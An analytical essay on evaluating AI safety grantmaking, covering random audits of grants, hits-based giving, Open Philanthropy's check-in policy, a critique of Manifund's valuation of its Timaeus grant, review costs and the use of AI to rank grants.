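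An AI safety audit could copy most of this procedure, particularly the table of exclusions and the second calculation that includes the excluded cases. Using outside scorers would improve on Open Philanthropy's self-scoring.

The evidence about accuracy doesn't apply to strategic decisions. The analysts were forbidden to recommend policy, so they could forecast a war correctly without anyone having to decide how to respond. They mostly looked no more than about a year ahead, and it was usually obvious afterwards whether the event had happened. A funder needs to know whether a new research group will make AI safer, and experts may still disagree about that ten years later. The study also relied on numerical forecasts that analysts had recorded for years before anyone scored them. Most AI safety organisations have not kept such records, at least in public.

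### Has anyone sampled AI safety decisions this way?

A limited search in December 2026 found no audit that drew a random sample of AI safety decisions and checked how they turned out. Sempere used a rule to choose what to review, but the two early rounds he reviewed can't represent nine years of grants.

The closest thing to a random sample came from the Long-Term Future Fund itself. In 2023, two of its managers, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, wanted to show donors what extra money would buy. Parikh ranked the previous six months of applications by average score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them. They then picked applications at random from each group. They had nearly completed the first four steps of an audit, since they started with a full list, divided it by quality and drew from it at random.

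Zhang then altered and blended the applications into fictional ones, to give examples without exposing anyone. One was a four-month stipend of $7,500 for a physics student moving into AI safety. The post was about which projects the fund might support, so it didn't follow up on any of them. If the managers kept a record of the real applications, someone could follow up on them now. Some of the groups fell below the fund's standard at the time, so the draw probably included projects that the fund refused, and a reviewer could compare these with the ones it supported.

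The Long-Term Future Fund's later post *The grant decision boundary* described nine fictionalised projects that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. Choosing borderline cases is a fair sampling rule, and they are especially useful for judging whether the fund's standard is too strict or too lenient. But the post didn't reveal which projects had been accepted, as one reader complained, and it gave no results.

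Outside evaluators have had fewer decisions to choose from. When Giving What We Can assessed Longview Philanthropy's fund for catastrophic risks, it saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations. Townsend (2023, *Evaluation report*) does not describe a random draw and explains that Longview had removed sensitive details from some files. Townsend saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined. The evaluators had about ten working days per organisation, including planning and discussion, and were mainly checking whether Longview's process worked as described. Six files may be enough for that, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate, particularly if Longview helped to choose them.

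A commenter on Nicolae's post suggested an approach that would take less work. A funder could automatically send all grantees their original applications, ask how far they had achieved their aims, and have someone audit a few answers at random to keep people honest. Another commenter doubted that self-assessments could be trusted and preferred even a cursory check by an outsider. The random audit would partly meet that objection, because it would show how often grantees' accounts were wrong. The Long-Term Future Fund already collected progress reports, so it could have started by checking 50 of those.

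## Is a full review worth its cost if a few successes matter most?

Even a well-designed audit may waste money if most of the grants it covers hardly matter. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths does as much good on average as one that is certain to prevent 500. A philanthropist's failure rate doesn't reflect the size of the successes, which have occasionally been large enough to make such bets attractive. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, paid for farming research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, which may have saved over a billion people from starvation.

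A funder that expects most of its grants to fail learns little from seeing one fail. Suppose 10% of a good grantmaker's grants are large successes, compared with 5% of a mediocre grantmaker's. If an observer thinks a grantmaker is equally likely to be good or mediocre, learning that one of its grants failed lowers the chance that it is good only from 50% to 49%, because good grantmakers fail almost as often as mediocre ones. That small change doesn't justify spending two weeks investigating the grant.

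### Open Philanthropy's change of plan

Open Philanthropy initially expected to review each of its grants in depth and publish the results, but it dropped this plan in 2018. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that because the grants were so risky, staff had not learned much from tracking each one closely.

Instead, a staff member would usually phone each grantee about every six months and record "updates, lessons, and impact". An update is news that raises or lowers expectations for the grant. A lesson is a change in the investigator's view of how to give well. Lessons are much rarer than updates, because the failure of a grant with a 50% chance of working needn't change anyone's mind. Impact means the grant made the world better or worse. Only major milestones count as impact, so a published paper or a new hire is just an update.

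Davis's example of a lesson was a programme that aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States and helped 58. Open Philanthropy's staff learned that American farmers were less interested than expected and that the visa process was harder, and they did not renew the grant. After it ended, two of the participating farms secured 59 visas for Haitian farmers. Davis acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might have stopped too early, or that the grant might already have done its job. The example of impact was a set of campaigns, funded mainly by $3 million from Open Philanthropy, that persuaded over 200 US companies to give up eggs from caged hens. But some pledges came before the money, and they may have made much or all of the later success inevitable.

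This is a sensible way for a funder to follow its own grants, but Open Philanthropy planned to publish mainly the especially informative cases, such as those with unusually clear or large lessons or impact. Davis described four clear results, three successes and one disappointment. Davis also said such clear results were the exception and named three grantees with no major news, but didn't give the total number of check-ins. Someone who read only the published cases would therefore see the dramatic results and almost none of the quiet ones, as they would if they relied on the decisions people remember.

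The public would probably learn least about AI safety. Davis found clear results especially rare in policy, advocacy and building new fields, which make up much of the community's work. Coefficient Giving still publishes selected successes in other areas. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) highlights achievements such as three million sickle cell tests, from a year in which the funder approved over $400 million in grants for people and farm animals.

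Under Open Philanthropy's 2018 policy, staff were still supposed to write a short note on every grant they checked. Open Philanthropy had given up deep reviews and full publication, but with very little extra work it could have used these notes to publish a yearly count of positive updates, negative updates and grants with no major news.

### Why the failures still need counting

Counting the failures would be useful even if each one teaches almost nothing, because the small amounts of evidence add up. If the grantmaker in the earlier example has ten large successes in 100 grants, the odds are about eight to one that they are good. If it took 200 grants to get the same ten successes, the odds are about 28 to one that they are mediocre. The observer needs to know how many grants failed, but not why each one did.

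Hurford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, wanted to test the whole approach in a similar way, because the well-known stories of hits-based giving might be survivorship bias, where people hear only about the bets that paid off. One idea was to take the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, add up the value of their largest successes and divide by everything they had spent. Hurford would be convinced if the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people.

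The plan later grew to include 40 grants from ten organisations, half of them hits-based and half guided by stronger evidence. Two people would rank the grants without knowing who had made them. Hurford offered $2,000 for the work, which he and a colleague expected to take about 70 hours, and a volunteer started on it. By August 2017 the plan had proved unworkable, because most of the big foundations had no public digital records of their grants and most of the others had none from before 2000. Funders who say their successes will make up for their failures should therefore at least keep a list of both.

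### A $143,000 grant valued at $7.6 million

While raising money for its regranting programme, Manifund (2026) argued that a few big successes are enough to show that the programme is worthwhile. It listed six, starting with Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the grant by treating Timaeus as if it had been a start-up:

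1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors, who were the first to fund it.
2. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.
3. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million.
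4. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a return of 53 times the money.
5. At that rate the $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

The main problem is that a later grant doesn't measure impact. A start-up's share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so early investors get richer when it rises. But Resolution's grant is money to be spent on research. If Resolution spent all $160 million and discovered nothing, Manifund's method would still produce a figure of $7.6 million. If Coefficient Giving had offered twice as much, the 2023 grant would look twice as good without anyone having done more research.

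The size of the grant is still some evidence about Timaeus, since a funder with its own AI safety staff was willing to risk so much money on the merged team. But Coefficient Giving was judging what Resolution might do, and it decided quickly. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, and only $108 million of it is certain. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs.

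Investors' share of a start-up also shrinks each time the company sells new shares. Timaeus received more money from Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, and $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Manifund's calculation assumes that donors bought the same fraction of Timaeus every year, but it doesn't reduce the 2023 donors' share as later donors bought in. If each year's donors had bought a fifth, the 2023 donors' share would have shrunk to 51% (0.8³) of its original size by 2026.

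| Assumptions | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets credit for 50% of the $160M instead of 20% | $19.1M |
| Only the certain $108M counts | $5.15M |
| Later donors reduce the earlier donors' share | $3.9M |
| Only $108M counts, and later donors reduce the share | $2.6M |

Three of the five values are below the $5.2 million that Manifund needs to beat.

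None of these figures account for what would have happened without Manifund. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a grant review written for Manifund, thought that Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, so the grant mainly let it start several months sooner and with more security. Austin Chen of Manifund recalled in the same post that regrantors had all thought Timaeus was obviously good but had each waited for someone else to pay, which suggests that another donor might have stepped in. But Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support had played a significant role in winning later grants. If there was a 20% chance that Timaeus would have failed without the grant, Manifund's own figure falls to $1.5 million plus the value of the earlier start.

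Comparing the result with the whole regranting budget accounts for the money lost on failed grants, but not for any harm they did. An investor can't lose more than the price of the shares, whereas a grant that makes a catastrophe more likely can do harm far greater than the loss of the money. Richardson worried that a $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI for a new test of AI models might have helped companies build more capable models, but he couldn't tell because the plans were confidential. He acknowledged that people disagree about whether faster progress is harmful.

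Finally, Manifund chose its successes after seeing the results. The six it lists cost about $741,000, or 14% of the money. Picking the best of many uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate its value. Manifund's dashboard covers 201 projects. If all of them were equally valuable, but estimates of their value were typically too high or too low by a factor of three, the best-looking project would seem about 20 times as valuable as a typical one.

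### What one large success can prove

Manifund's basic logic is sound. If one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, and the other grants did no serious harm, the programme was worth running, however many of them failed. To justify the programme on its own, the Timaeus grant must have done as much good as $5.2 million spent well elsewhere, or about 36 times its cost. That is possible, since early funding can matter far more than later funding, but Manifund would have to show it by examining what Timaeus discovered and whether the work made AI safer.

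Even a proven success wouldn't show whether Manifund is a better place to give than another fund, or which regrantors deserve more money. Manifund wants to raise $5 million and give "proven" regrantors $200,000 each initially. But among 22 regrantors, some will have had a great success by luck, so finding out who has good judgement requires looking at their other grants too. There is some evidence of skill in the Timaeus grant, because its main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and knew things about him that other donors didn't.

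### What a review would cost

Reviews take a lot of staff time. GiveWell staff said at their 2026 webinar that it is hard to gather and interpret information after a grant ends, and that they could do more reviews only once their team had grown. One of them travelled to Tanzania to ask officials what a grantee had done to increase the supply of a pneumonia drug.

But some of GiveWell's reviews led to better decisions. After finding that far fewer people than expected were using the chlorine dispensers, GiveWell did not renew its grant of around $65 million. GiveWell also learned from the success of the vaccination programme New Incentives, which had once been close to the minimum cost-effectiveness that GiveWell required. Staff concluded that they shouldn't refuse a grant just because its estimate falls slightly short. They learned from another review that they should have expected a coming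 presidential election to delay a malaria vaccine programme in Kenya. These are lessons in Davis's sense, and each came from a single grant. Such lessons may be harder to find in AI safety, where there is less to measure.

In the 2024 dispute over the Long-Term Future Fund's video game, one commenter guessed that a fund should spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation, but warned that funders might not like it. Another proposed 2% and suggested that $60,000, or about $75 an hour, would pay a very competent person for four to six months, enough time to review about three years of grants.

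The fund gave away just under $35 million in 820 grants. At $75 an hour, the two budgets would have bought this much work:

| Share of the fund's money | Cost | Hours of work | Hours per grant, all 820 | Hours per grant, 100 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $700,000 | 9,300 | 11 | 93 |
| 8% | $2.8M | 37,000 | 46 | 373 |

The smaller budget would be enough for a mix of the two. Someone could spend two hours on each of the 820 grants to check whether the grantee had delivered anything. Two reviewers could then examine 100 of the grants, each spending 35 hours per grant. Those 100 would include the suspected great successes, which a random sample could easily miss. This would take 8,640 hours and cost $648,000. Deep reviews of all 820 would cost several times more and probably wouldn't be worth it.

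Even at $700,000, the review would cost as much as about 16 average grants, so it would have to improve later decisions to be worthwhile. The Transformative AI Fund expects to give $4 million in 2026. If it gave that much each year for five years, the review would have to make those grants 3.5% more valuable to pay for itself. Coefficient Giving expects to give $1 billion in 2026, so a 0.07% improvement in that year's grants would be enough. The largest funders therefore have the strongest reason to pay for such a review, even of another fund's grants, though lessons from grants of $42,000 may not apply to grants of $20 million.

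### Naming grantees and discouraging risk

Public verdicts can hurt people, which is why Sempere withheld most of his. Richardson's post shows that a funder can sometimes publish criticism anyway. He named three regrants that seemed poorly suited to Manifund's programme, though Manifund stressed that it wasn't calling them bad. One was $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, had given from his regranting budget to his own organisation's new magazine, AI Frontiers. Manifund contacted Hendrycks and printed his objection that the magazine was only a couple of weeks old. He said his earlier grant for WMDP, a test of AI models' knowledge of dangerous subjects, would be a fairer example. A year later Manifund listed WMDP among its six successes. Hendrycks had a good point about timing, and readers could see it because Manifund printed his reply beside the criticism.

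Publishing totals without names would protect grantees better, and EA Funds has promised to include private grants in the Transformative AI Fund's totals. But grantees could still be identified if the totals cover too few grants. If a report lists a single film grant as a failure, anyone can look up the film in the public database. Reporting results only for groups of ten or more grants would mostly prevent this.

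Outsiders can't check such totals, so the fund should also open its private files to a reviewer who agrees to keep them confidential. Leaving those files out could make a fund look worse than it is. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said in 2024 that its notable advocacy grants were, unfortunately, private. Outside evaluation can also benefit funds. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the charity supports the Transformative AI Fund but doesn't recommend it because it hasn't yet evaluated the fund.

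A harder problem is that people who expect a review may choose safer projects. Suppose a researcher can choose between a 10% chance of a result worth 100 and a 90% chance of a result worth 5. The riskier project is worth 10 on average and the safer one 4.5, but a researcher who wants to avoid a public failure will pick the safer one. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI safety. The lead of the Long-Term Future Fund admitted in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* to avoiding some unusual grants because of legal and reputational risks, so grantees would probably respond to pressure too.

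Skipping reviews can also make it harder to learn from mistakes. One critic of the video game grant complained that if a fund expects most projects to fail, nothing can count as a mistake, and asked how the fund could then learn.

Labelling long shots in advance would help with both problems. A funder could mark a grant as having a 10% chance of a large success and describe what that success would look like. Nobody could then blame the grantee merely for failing, but others could still test the funder's judgement. If the 10% was right, 50 such grants should produce about five large successes, and the chance of none would be 0.5%. With 20 grants the chance of none would be 12%, so a funder would need to keep the labels for years before a lack of successes meant much.

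### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI could reduce the work of reviewing every grant. A Manifund staff member asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to look through all of Manifund's regrants and rank the best ones in retrospect. The staff member thought it did a pretty good job. Manifund's six successes were the ones Claude had ranked first to fifth and eighth.

This agreement is weak evidence that the ranking was accurate, because Manifund used the ranking to help choose its list. Manifund reports no test of the ranking against independent reviews. Two people could judge 50 regrants without seeing Claude's verdicts, and Manifund could then compare the results. The test should include obscure projects, since an AI that relies on public information may favour the projects that people have written most about, and could then repeat the focus on well-known projects on a larger scale.

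Even an imperfect AI could save a lot of work. Suppose 41 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants were large successes, and an AI could classify 90% of the successes and 90% of the other grants correctly. It would flag 37 of the successes and 78 of the other grants. People could then review the 115 flagged grants and a random 100 of the unflagged ones, 215 in all instead of 820. But the AI would miss four large successes, and one of those might be worth more than all the rest.

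GiveWell uses AI for narrower tasks. Its staff built a tool with Claude Code that collects health survey data and lets researchers query it. They also ask AI models to look for flaws in their analyses, and say the models have become much better at this. But an AI that reads reports depends on what people wrote in them. If it had read only the charity's own monitoring of the chlorine dispensers, it would probably have missed how few people used them.
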